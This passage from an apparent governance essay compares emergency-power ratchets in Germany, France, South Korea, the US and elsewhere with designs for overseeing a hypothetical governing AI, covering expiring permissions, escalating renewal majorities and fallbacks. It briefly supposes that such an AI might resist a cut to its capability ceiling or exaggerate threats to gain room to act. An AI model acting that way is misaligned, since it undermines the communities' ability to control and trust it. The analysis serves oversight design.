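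In the same article, they report that 86% of the democracies that declined substantially during a state of emergency later collapsed. This figure covers only countries already in serious trouble, so it is weak evidence about typical emergencies.

Controls of this kind cannot remove the main problem, which is that a leader who already plans to weaken democracy has good reason to declare an emergency. The declaration provides extra powers and an excuse for using them, and it looks constitutional. Lührmann and Rooney recognise this problem, comparing an emergency to a fever, which can be a symptom of illness and can also make the patient worse.

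A made-up example shows how strong the effect of such leaders could be. Suppose that 20 of 100 democracies have leaders who intend to erode democracy. Ten of these leaders declare an emergency, and so do ten of the other 80. Democracy erodes in 30% of the countries whose leaders intend to erode it and 10% of the rest, whether or not anyone declares an emergency. It then erodes in four of the 20 countries with an emergency (20%) and ten of the 80 without one (12.5%). Erosion is 60% more likely in countries with an emergency, even though the emergencies didn't cause any of it.

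The expert ratings may add to the problem. An expert who sees a president declare a dubious emergency may mark the country down for that alone, which would build part of the link into the data.

One way to separate the two explanations is to look at emergencies that leaders did not invent. Peltz's *The abuse of emergency provisions* does this for consolidated democracies between 1973 and 2018. Emergencies declared over natural disasters were not associated with democratic decline, but those declared over man-made events inside the country were. We would expect this if the leader's intentions mattered more than the legal powers. Another possible explanation is that everyone can see when a flood has gone down, while a government can claim for years that a hidden enemy is still at work. Peltz also found less abuse in countries with an independent high court and an opposition able to investigate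 the government.

The findings conflict with Posner and Vermeule's argument in *Emergencies and Democratic Failure* that democratic failure is no more likely in an emergency than in normal times. They were writing about what American courts should do, and a long-established democracy may well be safer than the average of the 60. But an average risk 59% or 75% higher in an emergency is at least a reason to ask for more evidence for their claim.

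### More power and more deaths in natural disasters

If emergency powers work, they should save lives when a disaster strikes. Bjørnskov and Voigt (2021), in *Emergencies*, tested this with disasters such as earthquakes, floods and epidemics, because governments do not cause most of them. They used up to 1,511 observations from 122 countries between 1990 and 2011 and counted only disasters that affected at least one person in a thousand.

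The two economists scored the emergency rules in each constitution on six features. Three cover how easily a government can declare an emergency: who may declare it, who else must agree, and which events justify it. The other three cover the powers the government gains, such as dissolving parliament, suspending rights, seizing property or censoring the press. They then compared the number of people killed in each country and year, allowing for the number affected, the country's income, population and type of government, and the previous year's deaths.

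More people died where the constitution gave the government greater emergency powers. The power to suspend basic rights accounted for most of this link. How easily the government could declare an emergency was not clearly linked to deaths overall, but in the larger earthquakes and floods, more people died where declaring one was easier.

Bjørnskov and Voigt also conclude that basic rights suffer more where an emergency is easier to declare, especially in a serious disaster. They find that in large disasters, repression of physical integrity rights, which protect people against abuses such as torture and political killing, increases with the benefits that an emergency gives the government. They suspect that governments use the extra powers for purposes other than rescue.

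The study shows an association, and countries did not receive their constitutions at random. The economists checked whether disaster-prone countries had written more generous emergency rules and found no sign of it. But a country that lets its president suspend rights may also have worse hospitals or more corrupt builders, in ways that the controls miss. The associations were the same whether or not the government had declared an emergency, which is some evidence for this, because they should be stronger during declared emergencies if using the powers causes deaths. The index also leaves out emergency powers in ordinary laws.

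Even with these limits, the study is evidence against the assumption that more power always brings more safety. It does not settle whether the power comes back down, and it leaves open how many years a country takes to return to normal, which is the main question about a ratchet.

Bjørnskov and Voigt's later paper, *The Architecture of Emergency Constitutions* (2024), shows that countries rarely give up constitutional emergency provisions permanently. By 2013, 171 countries had adopted them. Only seventeen have ever discarded them, and all of those except Austria brought them back. The typical constitution now accepts more kinds of event as grounds for an emergency than it did in 1950, although more constitutions also require a second body to approve the declaration. Governments sometimes ignore these rules, and 115 of the 853 declarations examined in *Unconstitutional States of Emergency*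 were unlawful.

### Who could end it in Germany, France and South Korea

**Germany, 1919 to 1933.** Article 48 of the Weimar constitution let the president take emergency measures to restore public order, including suspending several basic rights. The Reichstag, the elected parliament, could end any of these measures by a simple majority, but Article 25 let the president dissolve it.

Friedrich Ebert, the first president, used Article 48 often between 1919 and 1924, first against uprisings and then against the economic crisis of 1923. The powers came back down when he ended the military emergency in early 1924, and presidents hardly used the article for the next six years. But he had set the precedent that an economic problem could justify an emergency decree.

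In July 1930 Chancellor Heinrich Brüning could not get his budget through the Reichstag, so President Paul von Hindenburg enacted it by decree. The Reichstag had the right to revoke the decree and voted to do so. Hindenburg dissolved the Reichstag the same day and issued a revised decree. At the election that September, the Nazis went from 12 seats to 107. The Social Democrats, the largest party, then tolerated Brüning's decrees because they feared another election. In 1932 the Reichstag passed only five laws, while Hindenburg issued about sixty emergency decrees.

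After the Reichstag fire of February 1933, Hindenburg signed a decree that suspended basic rights "until further notice". Hitler's government kept it in force until 1945. *When Democracy Breaks* groups Weimar with the democracies that returned only after outside powers had defeated the country in war. It cites India as a democracy that repaired itself after the emergency of 1975.

**France, 2015 to 2017.** President François Hollande declared a state of emergency on the night of the Paris attacks in November 2015. A 1955 law let the government maintain it for only twelve days without parliament. Each extension required a new law, so the emergency would end if parliament didn't pass one.

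The French parliament extended the state of emergency six times. In July 2016 President Hollande announced that it would end later that month. The same evening, a man drove a lorry into a crowd in Nice and killed 86 people, and parliament added another six months.

The emergency ended on 1 November 2017, two days after President Emmanuel Macron signed a law that put milder forms of its main powers into ordinary law. Officials could still search homes, but only with a judge's permission. Instead of putting suspects under house arrest, they could order them to stay within an area at least as large as a town. They could also close places of worship and set up security zones. These powers were temporary until parliament made them permanent in 2021.

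France reduced its exceptional powers part of the way, with more supervision by judges, and then stopped. Counting only declared emergencies would miss the powers that remained. Some of those powers may have been justified, since the threat had not gone away.

**South Korea, 2024.** President Yoon Suk-yeol declared martial law at about 10:30 p.m. on 3 December. According to the Israel Democracy Institute's *Summary* of a study of five countries, an order then banned political activity, and the military had instructions to seize the parliament and election commission buildings. South Korea's constitution requires the president to lift martial law if a majority of all members of parliament demands it. Members climbed fences to get into the parliament building while staff blocked the soldiers' way with furniture. At about 1 a.m., 190 of the 300 members voted to end martial law, with none against.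 Yoon lifted it at about 4:30 a.m. and later lost his office.

On paper, the South Korean parliament had much the same power as the Reichstag, but Yoon had no legal way to dissolve it. He could stop the vote only by force. The Israel Democracy Institute attributes his failure to the crowds who turned out, the parliamentary staff and some reluctance among the security forces. If the soldiers had reached the chamber earlier and been willing to clear it, the constitutional rule might have made very little difference.

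The French parliament was never in danger and could have ended the emergency at any renewal. Its members were unwilling to, because after each attack a vote to end it would have looked reckless.

### Agamben and the permanent exception

The Italian philosopher Giorgio Agamben thinks cases like the French one show how modern states work. In *State of Exception* (2003), he argues that governments have gradually made suspending ordinary law a normal way of governing. He traces this from the First World War, when parliaments in many countries let the executive make laws by decree, to the American detention of suspected terrorists without trial after 2001. In his view, an exception that never ends blurs the difference between democracy and absolute rule.

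In February 2020 Agamben applied his claim that exceptions become permanent to Italy's first measures against Covid-19, which he considered out of proportion to the danger. Italy ended its Covid emergency in March 2022, after just over two years. This counts against the claim, although two years is a long time, and Agamben could reply that people had learned to accept such measures.

Other countries varied widely. Lührmann, Edgell and Maerz (2020), in *Pandemic Backsliding*, judged in April 2020 that Covid measures put democracy at high risk in 48 countries but not at risk in 47 others. These were early estimates of risk. Still, if all modern states were drifting into permanent exception, we would expect fewer governments to have handled the pandemic without threatening democratic standards. Agamben's description fits Hungary much better. The Israel Democracy Institute reports that Hungary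 had successive and sometimes overlapping emergencies from 2015, first over migration, then Covid-19, then the war in Ukraine.

Another reply is that Agamben uses the word "exception" for powers that affect people very differently, which hides whether anyone can still stop the government. A French suspect could challenge a restriction in court, and in 2016 the Constitutional Council struck down a rule that let police copy computer data during emergency searches. Many of the men held at Guantánamo Bay had no court to turn to for years.

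He is right that an official end date can mislead. The French powers became normal when the emergency ended, and a list of declared emergencies would not show that they remained in force.

### When a restriction outlasts its reason

Limits on power can also persist. After a scandal, a government may restrict an agency and then keep or widen the restriction beyond what the scandal justified. Posner and Vermeule discuss an optimistic version of this idea, a "libertarian ratchet" in which emergencies strengthen rights, and find it no more convincing than the usual ratchet argument. A documented case from American intelligence suggests that a downward ratchet on an agency's powers is at least possible.

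In 1975 and 1976 a Senate committee led by Frank Church revealed that the FBI and other agencies had spied on American citizens, including civil rights leaders. Congress responded in 1978 with a law that required a special court to approve foreign intelligence surveillance inside the country. Judges and officials came to read the law as forbidding prosecutors to use this surveillance to get around ordinary criminal warrants. In 1995 the Justice Department issued procedures for contact between intelligence agents and prosecutors. FBI staff applied these much more broadly than the department had intended, and many believed that they could not share any intelligence with criminal investigators, a barrier that people called "the wall".

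In August 2001 an FBI agent investigating the bombing of an American warship asked to join the search for Khalid al-Mihdhar, a suspected member of al-Qaeda who had entered the United States. An FBI analyst told him that the wall between intelligence and criminal investigations prevented it. He replied in an email that someday someone would die. Al-Mihdhar was one of the hijackers on 11 September. The 9/11 Commission concluded in its 2004 report that the analyst had misunderstood the rules and that the agent could have joined the search.

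Congress loosened the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act within seven weeks of the September 11 attacks. In 2002 an appeals court ruled that the 1978 law had never required intelligence and criminal investigators to be kept apart.

The original reason for the restriction remained, since intelligence agencies can still spy on citizens. But staff had extended the restriction to cases where that reason didn't apply, and officials removed it only after a catastrophe. Nobody can know whether the agent would have found al-Mihdhar in time.

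An official may lose a career for sharing forbidden information but is seldom blamed for withholding information that could have been shared, because the harm is usually invisible. After an attack, withholding becomes the greater risk. The French members of parliament who kept extending the emergency and the FBI staff who kept extending the wall were probably both avoiding the mistake that people would notice.

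### Which mechanisms would affect a governing AI?

Econlib (2006) distinguishes ratchets that officials plan from those that happen because keeping a temporary measure is the easiest course. For the planned kind, it cites a 1940 interview with Robert Ley, who ran Nazi Germany's labour organisation. A planned ratchet requires somebody who wants power, while the other kind needs only people who want to keep their jobs, protection or good name.

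| Mechanism | How it could affect the ceiling | Does it need ambition? |
|---|---|---|
| New agencies | Staff and suppliers hired for the extra 50 units argue for keeping them | No, only an interest in keeping the work |
| Beneficiaries | Communities that now rely on stronger protection vote against a cut | No |
| Precedent | The next request starts from 150 units, because that level was once acceptable | No |
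| Changed expectations | People regard any successful attack as proof that the ceiling is too low | No |
| Fear of blame | After an attack, nobody dares to lower the ceiling; after an AI scandal, nobody dares to raise it | No |
| A leader who wants to stay in power | A community's ruler exaggerates a threat to turn the AI on rivals | Yes |

Most of these would operate even if the AI were well designed and perfectly obedient, because they work through the people around it.

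Lührmann and Rooney's result is harder to apply to a governing AI. Much of the erosion they measured may come from presidents and prime ministers who wanted to escape elections, which an AI doesn't face. So the 75% figure doesn't estimate how much more likely a governing AI would be to misbehave during an emergency raise. An AI may still resist a cut to its capability ceiling for the sake of its goal, but nobody knows how often.

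An ambitious community leader with enough allies among the forty might also declare a drone emergency to have the AI search a rival's workshops. The Weimar case would then apply fairly directly, especially if the same leader could suspend the body entitled to end the emergency.

Vermeule's question about rational legislators offers a way to tell a ratchet from a lesson learned. After the drone emergency, the communities could ask which ceiling they would choose if they had never granted the raise but knew everything they know now. If they would choose 150 units because the threat was always worse than they had thought, the baseline was too low. The raise is a ratchet if they would choose 100 and are keeping 150 only because they have sent their patrols home and hired the staff.

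## Do expiry dates and renewal votes work?

Expiry dates end some powers on time, mostly where the danger has visibly passed or where the people who must renew a power can safely refuse. Elsewhere, renewal tends to become routine, and a government that loses a renewal vote can often get the same power from another law. Requiring a larger majority each time makes routine renewal harder, but it doesn't stop a coalition that already has the largest majority required. A governing AI's permissions could also expire without anyone having to revoke them, but they might expire during an attack.

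### Which way a limit lapses

With an expiry clause, the communities that want to keep a higher ceiling need a majority, rather than those that want to lower it. Suppose the forty communities raise the ceiling from 100 units to 150 with no end date, and 21 votes can lower it again. Twenty communities can then keep the ceiling at 150 by voting no or staying away. If the raise instead ends after sixty days unless 21 communities renew it, the same twenty can end it by voting no or staying away. The two rules lead to different outcomes whenever the communities are evenly split, distracted or unable to meet. The Roman six-month term, if it bound dictators at all, worked like an expiry clause.

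An expiry date helps only if it applies to a power, because a limit that expires disappears unless someone acts to renew it. New START, a treaty between the United States and Russia, limited each country to 1,550 deployed strategic nuclear warheads. It took effect in February 2011 for ten years and permitted one extension of up to five years, which the two governments used in 2021. Russia suspended its participation in 2023 but said it would keep to the limits, and in September 2025 President Vladimir Putin offered to observe them for another year if the United States did too. No binding agreement followed, and the treaty expired on 5 February 2026.

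Expiry dates can also remove checks on power. After the Watergate scandal, Congress created independent counsels to investigate senior officials, but gave the law an expiry date. It lapsed in 1992, Congress revived it in 1994, and it lapsed for good in 1999.

An emergency raise should therefore have an end date, but the baseline ceiling should not. If the agreement that sets the baseline has to end, it should keep the old ceiling in force until the communities adopt a new one.

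### Ackerman's escalating majority

Ackerman (2004) proposed the best-known version of the escalating majority in *The Emergency Constitution*. Writing after the attacks of 11 September 2001, he wanted to let governments detain suspects for a short time without letting the emergency become permanent. The table applies his timetable to the forty communities.

| Period | Support needed | Votes out of 40 | Communities that can end it by refusing |
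|---|---|---|---|
| First week, or up to two weeks if the legislature is not in session | None: the executive acts alone | – | – |
| Next two or three months | Simple majority | 21 | 20 |
| Next two months | 60% | 24 | 17 |
| Next two months | 70% | 28 | 13 |
| Every two months after that | 80% | 32 | 9 |

Part of Ackerman's case is about the detainees, because six months in custody disrupts a life far more than a week does. His other reasons apply to almost any exceptional power. A vote every two months marks the power as provisional and forces a public debate about whether it is still necessary. A bare majority could keep approving it until it seemed normal, but he thinks modern societies are too divided to sustain an 80% majority unless the attacks continue. A governing party also finds it harder to campaign as the country's saviour if the emergency depends on its opponents' votes. An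 executive who will soon need those votes has a reason to use the power mildly.

The rising threshold also gives cautious legislators a respectable way to change sides. Ackerman imagines one who has voted for the emergency twice, praises the president for getting the situation under control, and then votes no. The vote is 79 to 21, just short of the required 80%, and the emergency ends. As evidence that such legislators exist, he cites the Congress that passed the Patriot Act, the main American surveillance law after the September 11 attacks. In the House of Representatives, 115 members sided with the American Civil Liberties Union on 80% of the issues it tracked, and 88 would be enough to block an 80% vote. But opposing surveillance bills is easier than voting to end an emergency, because a legislator who does that may be blamed if another attack follows.

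He acknowledges that the scheme gives an executive more reason to hide mistakes, because the executive needs the opposition's support. He would therefore give the opposition a majority on the committees that oversee the emergency, with immediate access to all documents. The communities would need something similar, because much of what they know about a raise would come from the AI.

South Africa already had a simple escalator. A majority of its National Assembly can approve an emergency for 21 days and then for up to three months, but each later renewal needs 60%. Ackerman doubted that this was enough, because the African National Congress had won 266 of the 400 seats in 1999 and could reach 60% alone. It won only 159 in 2024, so it would now need votes from other parties. The right percentages therefore depend on how votes are likely to divide.

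### Tribe and Gudridge's objections

In *The Anti-Emergency Constitution*, Tribe and Gudridge (2004) doubted that the scheme would keep emergencies short or rare. Even a few months of exceptional power can add up, they wrote, since "hundreds of days is not a short time". If attacks came every five years and each led to six months of emergency, the country would spend a tenth of its time under exceptional powers. They also expected that having a ready-made procedure would encourage politicians to use it, because few would want to tell victims' families that an attack was too small to count. After several false alarms, the public might stop taking emergency declarations seriously.

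They also objected to the kind of power involved. Ackerman's state of emergency gives the executive broad powers for a short time, whereas preventing terrorism may mostly require narrow, permanent powers, such as those needed to sort and share information well. The same applies to a governing AI. If the new drones are a permanent threat, a series of sixty-day raises is the wrong response, and the communities should consider a slightly higher baseline with tight rules on its use.

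Tribe and Gudridge also feared that repeated votes would push legislators to extremes. They drew on the legal scholar Cass Sunstein, who found that people who largely agree tend to become more extreme as they deliberate, and that doubters often go along with an apparent consensus. The majority could therefore gain waverers with each vote as the threshold rose.

Ackerman (2004), in *This Is Not a War*, replied that Sunstein had studied jurors, who are new to such decisions, while politicians hear competing arguments every day. He added that nobody thinks the two-thirds rule for overriding a president's veto makes overrides more likely. This is a good answer to the idea that high thresholds cause polarization, but it applies less to a series of votes on the same question, where members may find it awkward to reverse themselves.

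The two sides disagreed most about courts. Tribe and Gudridge thought Ackerman relied too heavily on legislative procedure and too little on rights that judges enforce. Ackerman answered that judges tend to defer to the government just after an attack, but that his proposal still needed them to stop a president who ignored the deadline. He conceded that no institution would help if too few citizens supported the legislators who voted no.

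Another critic, the law professor David Cole, pointed out that different powers may need different time limits. Ackerman preferred one vote on the whole package, because separate votes would blur responsibility and let agencies lobby quietly for the powers they liked. In the drone emergency, one vote would cover the extra processors, robots and permissions. The public could follow it easily, but communities that wanted to keep only the robots would have to renew everything.

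### How renewal becomes routine

The US National Emergencies Act of 1976 shows that an expiry date achieves little when the person using a power can also renew it. From the Depression to the Cold War, Congress had passed 470 laws that gave presidents extra powers during a national emergency, and presidents had left old emergencies in force. The emergency Harry Truman declared in 1950, during the Korean War, later served as a basis for the embargo on Cuba.

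The act ended the existing emergencies. It made each new one lapse after a year unless the president renewed it, and required both houses of Congress to consider every six months whether to end it. They could end it at any time by majority votes that the president could not veto.

The yearly deadline has rarely constrained presidents, because they can renew an emergency by publishing a notice and informing Congress. Jimmy Carter declared an emergency over Iran in 1979, and his successors have kept renewing it. By 2004, according to Ackerman, neither house had held any of the reviews due every six months, and the courts had offered no remedy.

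Congress lost its stronger check in 1983, when the Supreme Court ruled in *INS v. Chadha*, a deportation case, that Congress cannot overturn an executive decision without sending its own decision to the president to sign or veto. Since Congress amended the emergencies act in 1985 to comply, ending an emergency over the president's objection has required the two-thirds vote in both houses needed to override a veto. A president with the support of 34 of the 100 senators can therefore keep an emergency going, whereas 21 senators could end one in the last stage of Ackerman's scheme.

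Congress tested the amended rule in 2019, after President Donald Trump declared an emergency to pay for a border wall. Both houses voted to end the emergency, and Trump vetoed their resolution. The House of Representatives voted 248 to 181 to override him, 38 votes short of two-thirds. Congress did end the Covid-19 emergency in April 2023, but that time the president, Joe Biden, signed the resolution.

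Legislators can also avoid such a vote. The act gives a committee 15 calendar days to report on a resolution to end an emergency. To avoid a vote on the emergency behind some of Trump's tariffs, the House majority adopted a rule in March 2025 that the remaining days of that year's session would not count as calendar days.

Ackerman argues that his scheme would work better because the emergency would end unless Congress voted to extend it. A president is happy for Congress to skip a review that could only take power away, but would demand a vote if the power were about to lapse. This is persuasive about whether legislators would vote, but not about how they would vote.

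Israel's parliament can declare an emergency for up to a year at a time, but a simple majority can renew it without limit, and the country has been in a declared emergency since 1948. One reason, according to *Permanent Emergency* (Johnson, 2026), a law journal's blog post, is that some other rules are valid only during an emergency, so members who want to keep those rules have to keep the emergency. The communities would have the same problem if they let other rules or contracts depend on the raised ceiling.

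El Salvador is a harder case for Ackerman, because its threshold was high from the start. In March 2022, after a wave of gang killings, the Legislative Assembly suspended several rights for thirty days. Suspending the usual limits on detention requires the votes of three-quarters of the deputies, and each extension requires a new decree. By March 2026 the Assembly had extended the measure more than forty times, and the authorities had arrested more than 80,000 people. The extensions continued after the official murder rate had fallen from about 18 per 100,000 people in 2021 to about 2 in 2024.

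At the 2024 election President Nayib Bukele's party won 54 of the 60 seats, enough to pass an 80% vote without allies. The crackdown's popularity helped it win. An exceptional power that people believe is working can therefore produce the majority that renews it. An AI that stopped every drone attack might likewise win the forty communities' votes to renew its raised ceiling, even if a smaller raise would have been enough to stop the attacks.

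The record of Section 702 of the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act is more mixed. It lets American agencies collect the messages of foreigners abroad, including those they exchange with Americans, without individual warrants. Congress passed it in 2008 with an expiry date and renewed it in 2012, 2018 and 2024. The deadlines led to serious debate. In 2024 a proposal to require a warrant for searching the collected data for Americans' messages failed in the House on a 212 to 212 tie. The final law tightened some rules on searches, but it also widened the range of companies that must help and set the next expiry for April 2026.

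Missing the 2024 deadline would not have stopped the surveillance immediately. A special court approves the programme for a year at a time, and its approvals can outlast the law. The court had just issued new ones that ran until April 2025.

### What happens to laws with end dates

Congress set sixteen of the Patriot Act's surveillance sections to expire at the end of 2005, then made fourteen of them permanent in 2006. It renewed the other two several times and narrowed one of them in 2015, after Edward Snowden revealed that the government was using it to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Both lapsed in March 2020 because the two houses and the president couldn't agree on new terms, rather than because Congress had decided that the danger was over.

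American states have more experience, because many passed laws in the 1970s that closed public agencies unless the legislature renewed them. The campaign group Common Cause surveyed about 1,500 of these reviews in 1982. Roughly a fifth of the agencies closed, about a third continued with changes, and most of the others continued much as before. This suggests that expiry dates can work when little is at stake, as with a minor licensing board, which has far fewer defenders than an emergency power does just after an attack.

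In Britain, some temporary powers have expired on schedule and others have led to permanent laws. Most of the temporary powers in the Coronavirus Act of 2020 ended after two years, as the act provided. Parliament rushed through the Prevention of Terrorism (Temporary Provisions) Act in 1974 after bombings in Birmingham, and kept renewing or replacing it until 2000, when it passed a permanent law. Anyone could follow the epidemic in published figures, but a terrorist threat is much harder to check, as are hidden drone workshops.

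### Ending an emergency and declaring another

A government that expects to lose a renewal vote can let the emergency end and then declare a new one, which might need only a simple majority. To prevent this, Ackerman proposes in a footnote that after an emergency ends, the threshold for a new one should fall at the same rate it rose. If renewal would have required 80%, a new emergency would need 70% after two months, 60% after four and a simple majority after six.

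This slows the manoeuvre without preventing it. A coalition with 55% of the votes could declare a two-month emergency, wait two months for the threshold to fall from 60% to a simple majority, and start again. A coalition with 65% could begin with four months, but would then also have to wait for as long as it spent in emergency. In the long run, any coalition with more than half but less than 80% of the votes can have an emergency about half the time.

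A limit on cumulative days would prevent this. The communities could allow the AI no more than 120 days above its baseline in any 365-day period. The period should be rolling, because a limit for each calendar year would allow 120 days up to New Year's Eve and another 120 from New Year's Day.

The limit should also count every day the ceiling is raised, whatever the reason for the raise. Austria began checking travellers at its border with Slovenia in 2015, and in later years it extended the checks by ordering one six-month period after another. In 2022 the European Union's Court of Justice ruled that the rules allowed at most six months of checks for any one threat, and that a country needed a new threat to start again. Austria then cited new threats and kept the checks.

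Absolute limits have a drawback, which Ackerman saw in Poland's constitution. The constitution allows an emergency of up to ninety days and only one extension, of up to sixty days, even if the danger continues. He thought this gap between law and reality would invite lawlessness.

In 2021, Poland's government declared an emergency along the border with Belarus, where large numbers of migrants were trying to cross, and used the one extension it was allowed. When that ended, parliament passed an ordinary law that let the interior minister keep people out of the border zone. France had similarly moved its emergency powers into ordinary law. During the pandemic, South Africa avoided its 60% rule by declaring a state of disaster under an ordinary statute, and a minister then extended the state of disaster for about two years.

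Each government had an easier way to get the powers it wanted. Ackerman recognised this problem and wanted any law setting up his scheme to repeal the older powers that would let a president bypass it.

For the forty communities, the most dangerous way to bypass a renewal vote is to raise the baseline permanently. Suppose a third renewal needs 32 votes but raising the baseline needs only 21. A coalition of 25 could then make the extra units permanent even though it lacks the votes to keep them for another sixty days. Raising the baseline should therefore require at least as many votes as the hardest renewal, and the process should take longer.

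### Permissions that run out by themselves

A legal deadline sets the date when a power should end, but somebody still has to stop using it. Software can instead check an expiry date before every action and block any action after that date.

*A Five-Plane Reference Architecture for Runtime Governance of Production AI Agents* (Tallam, 2026) describes a way to do this when AI agents pass work to one another. Each permission has its own time limit. An agent can pass on some of its permissions but can't create wider ones, and the last agent in a chain can use only the unexpired permissions that every agent before it also holds. If the communities' permission for the extra 50 units ends on day 60, but the AI tells its border-watching program that it may use them until day 90, the program still loses them on day 60.

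The design also fails closed, meaning an action goes ahead only if it passes every control that applies to it. In tests of the core software, the limits on delegation held every time, but Tallam has not yet evaluated a full system with working agents.

deVadoss (2026), in *Conformance as a Distribution*, also specifies what happens next. Permission to operate covers one fixed version of an AI system, with a maximum failure rate and a named fallback. The fallback takes over when the permission expires, when monitoring raises an alarm, or when the system no longer matches the approved version. For the governing AI, the fallback could be 100 units plus the communities' own patrols.

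Technical expiry shifts the burden of action further than a legal deadline does. If the AI kept using 150 units after a legal deadline, the communities would have to make it stop. With technical expiry, the extra processors turn off on day 60, and anyone who wants them back on needs new permission. The AI must not control the clock, and nobody should be able to redefine a day as the House of Representatives did. Expiry can't undo what the AI made or learned during the raise, or stop it from arguing for a renewal.

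Each renewal is another chance to approve an AI that is no longer safe. Suppose the communities test the AI before every renewal, and the test wrongly passes an unacceptable AI up to 5% of the time. Over ten such tests, the chance that an unacceptable AI passes at least once can reach 40%. As one remedy, deVadoss considers starting with a permitted error of 2.5% and halving it at each later test, so that the total never exceeds 5%. Each renewal then requires stronger evidence than the last, much as an escalating majority requires more votes each time.

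A good AI would often fail such tests. If the communities run 100 trials and want to rule out a failure rate of 5% or more, the AI must succeed in all 100 to pass even the first test. An AI with a true failure rate of 2% would do that only about 13% of the time. By the fourth test, 100 successes out of 100 would not be enough, and the communities would need at least 113. deVadoss also describes a looser rule that limits the share of wrong approvals instead of the chance of ever making one. It keeps more good systems running, but the stricter rule seems more suitable where a single wrong approval could be irreversible. He tested his proposals only on synthetic data.

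A permission could also expire during a crisis. In December 2018 an expired certificate in Ericsson software cut off mobile data for millions of people on Britain's O2 network for most of a day, although nobody had decided to turn the service off. Attackers who knew when a governing AI's permission would expire could plan for that date.

The communities could reduce this danger by voting well before the deadline, perhaps on day 45, and by withdrawing the extra units in steps. They should not let the AI extend its own permission whenever it detects an attack, because the AI would then supply the evidence for its own extra power.

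The harm from a lapse depends mainly on the fallback. deVadoss argues that regulators should count a fallback's drawbacks as well as the failures it prevents. Suppose the AI misses 2% of attacks with 150 units and the fallback misses 5%. Suppose also that, for each attempted attack, running the fallback does other harm equal to 1% of a successful attack. Over ten attempted attacks, a lapse would then do extra harm equal to 0.4 of a successful attack. If losing control of the AI would be as bad as a hundred successful attacks, the communities should let the raise lapse whenever continuing it would add more than 0.4 percentage points to the risk of losing control.

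If the communities have let their patrols decline and the fallback misses half of all attacks, the same lapse leads to 4.9 successful attacks. They should then renew unless renewal adds almost five percentage points to the risk of losing control. With a fallback that poor, they would probably renew every time, so the expiry date would make little difference.

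## Who should be allowed to raise the ceiling, lower it and end an exception?

No single body should be able to request a higher ceiling, confirm that the threat is real, approve the raise and decide when it ends. Splitting these jobs protects the communities only if the people doing them can judge independently, which they can't if they all rely on the same evidence or fear the same patron. Lowering the ceiling should usually be easier than raising it, but if it is too easy, attackers can get it lowered to weaken the guardian.

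### Six jobs

In the drone emergency, somebody has to do each of the following:

- Propose the raise: ask for 150 units for sixty days and state the task.
- Certify the threat: confirm that the drones exist and that 100 units can't stop them.
- Approve the raise: decide whether the danger justifies the risk.
- Carry it out: switch on the extra processors.
- Audit it: check what the AI does with them.
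- End it: return the AI to 100 units, early if possible.

Certifying and approving are different tasks, though people easily confuse them. Engineers can find out whether the drones are too fast for the AI. But accepting a one in ten thousand chance of losing control is a choice about how much risk to live with, and engineers have no special right to make it for everyone else. Rost cites the philosopher David Estlund, who calls the step from knowing better to being entitled to rule the "expert/boss fallacy".

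Problems arise when one body has two of these jobs. A proposer who also certifies the threat can invent one, and an approver who also controls the switches can skip the vote. If the auditor reports only to the approver, the approver may not pass on awkward results.

Many constitutions don't name anyone who must approve a state of emergency. The Comparative Constitutions Project's *State of Emergency* (2011) covers 522 past and present constitutions that mention emergencies. The first chamber of the legislature must approve the declaration in 27% of them, both chambers in 15% and the cabinet in 6%. Another 49% either require no approval or don't say who gives it.

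### Six candidates

A small executive, such as a council of three chosen by the communities, could act within minutes. But it could also gain from an emergency, because it would direct a stronger AI and could present itself as everyone's protector. It is therefore a reasonable body to propose a raise, and perhaps to order one for the first few days, but a poor one to decide when the raise ends.

An assembly with one vote for each community gives the decision to those who would suffer from either mistake. The political theorist Hélène Landemore argues that a varied group can decide better than individual experts because its members notice different things. But an assembly takes time to meet and relies on others for most of its facts, and a majority of its members may want the AI to search a rival's workshops. Rost adds that Landemore's argument is about people, whose minds work in broadly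 similar ways, so it may not show that an assembly can outthink a very different kind of mind.

Experts on an independent board could judge technical evidence and wouldn't have to worry about the next election. But the political scientist Robert Dahl doubted that any identifiable group has the knowledge and virtue that rule by experts requires. Independent bodies also tend to expand their mandates beyond what their creators intended. Many of the people qualified to serve on a board concerned with drones and processors would have worked for the companies that sell them.

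A court is best placed to decide whether a raise stays within the AI's mandate. If the AI starts searching toy factories, for example, judges can decide whether the word "drone" covers toys without deciding whether the search is wise. Rost recommends this kind of independent ruling where the boundaries of a mandate are unclear. A mandate can also grow because legislatures keep voting to give a successful AI more work, for which he recommends a constitution that is harder to change, or because the AI exceeds its powers in a crisis, for which he recommends a crisis procedure written in advance.

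Courts are weaker against people who change the rules lawfully. Rogers and Bisarya, in *Constitutional Design After Backsliding*, describe how Poland's governing party took control of the judiciary, the prosecutors and much of the media between 2015 and 2019 with only a simple majority and no constitutional amendment. Leaders who want to weaken democracy usually attack the courts first, and a court that keeps blocking popular measures may increase support for them.

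Members of a citizens' panel chosen by lot don't have to seek re-election, and nobody can bribe them in advance because nobody knows who they will be. In 2016 and 2017 Ireland asked 99 citizens to consider its abortion law, and voters later approved a change broadly similar to the one the panel had recommended. A random draw is also unlikely to give a minority view a majority on the panel. If 40% of people want to continue a raise, the chance that most members of a panel of 100 will want to is less than 2%.

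The panel's main weakness is that whoever prepares its briefing can influence the result. Its members also vote only once and can't lose their jobs for deciding badly. Not having a job at stake could make them good at ending an exception, since a politician may keep an unnecessary raise for fear of being blamed for the next attack.

The AI will often know the most about the drones, which is a reason to let it propose raising the ceiling. In *Superintelligent Software Engineering*, Gholinejad (2026) offers a rule for AI agents that write software: "Agents propose; accountable humans dispose". He states as his opinion that human authority should stay where it is as agents become more capable.

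In *State v. Loomis* (2016), the Wisconsin Supreme Court similarly let judges consult COMPAS, a program that predicts whether a defendant will reoffend, but required warnings about its limitations and didn't let the score determine the sentence. Rost points out that the distinction between advising and deciding works there because judges can still form their own view.

An AI that wants more room to act has a reason to exaggerate threats, so it should not certify that a threat exists or approve a raise of its own ceiling. A request to lower the ceiling is more credible because it goes against the AI's interest in having more room to act. The communities should still check the request, since an attacker may have deceived the AI.

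### Central banks and yellow cards

Many democracies let a central bank set interest rates because elected politicians are tempted to stimulate the economy now and leave the inflation for later. In Rost's account, three checks accompany this independence. The bank provides transparency by publishing minutes and holding press conferences, its leaders must justify their decisions to the legislature, and politicians can sanction bad work by choosing someone else for the next term. If one check is weak, the others can still work. For example, a bank that publishes little may face hard questions in parliament, and a governor who answers them smoothly may still be denied another term.

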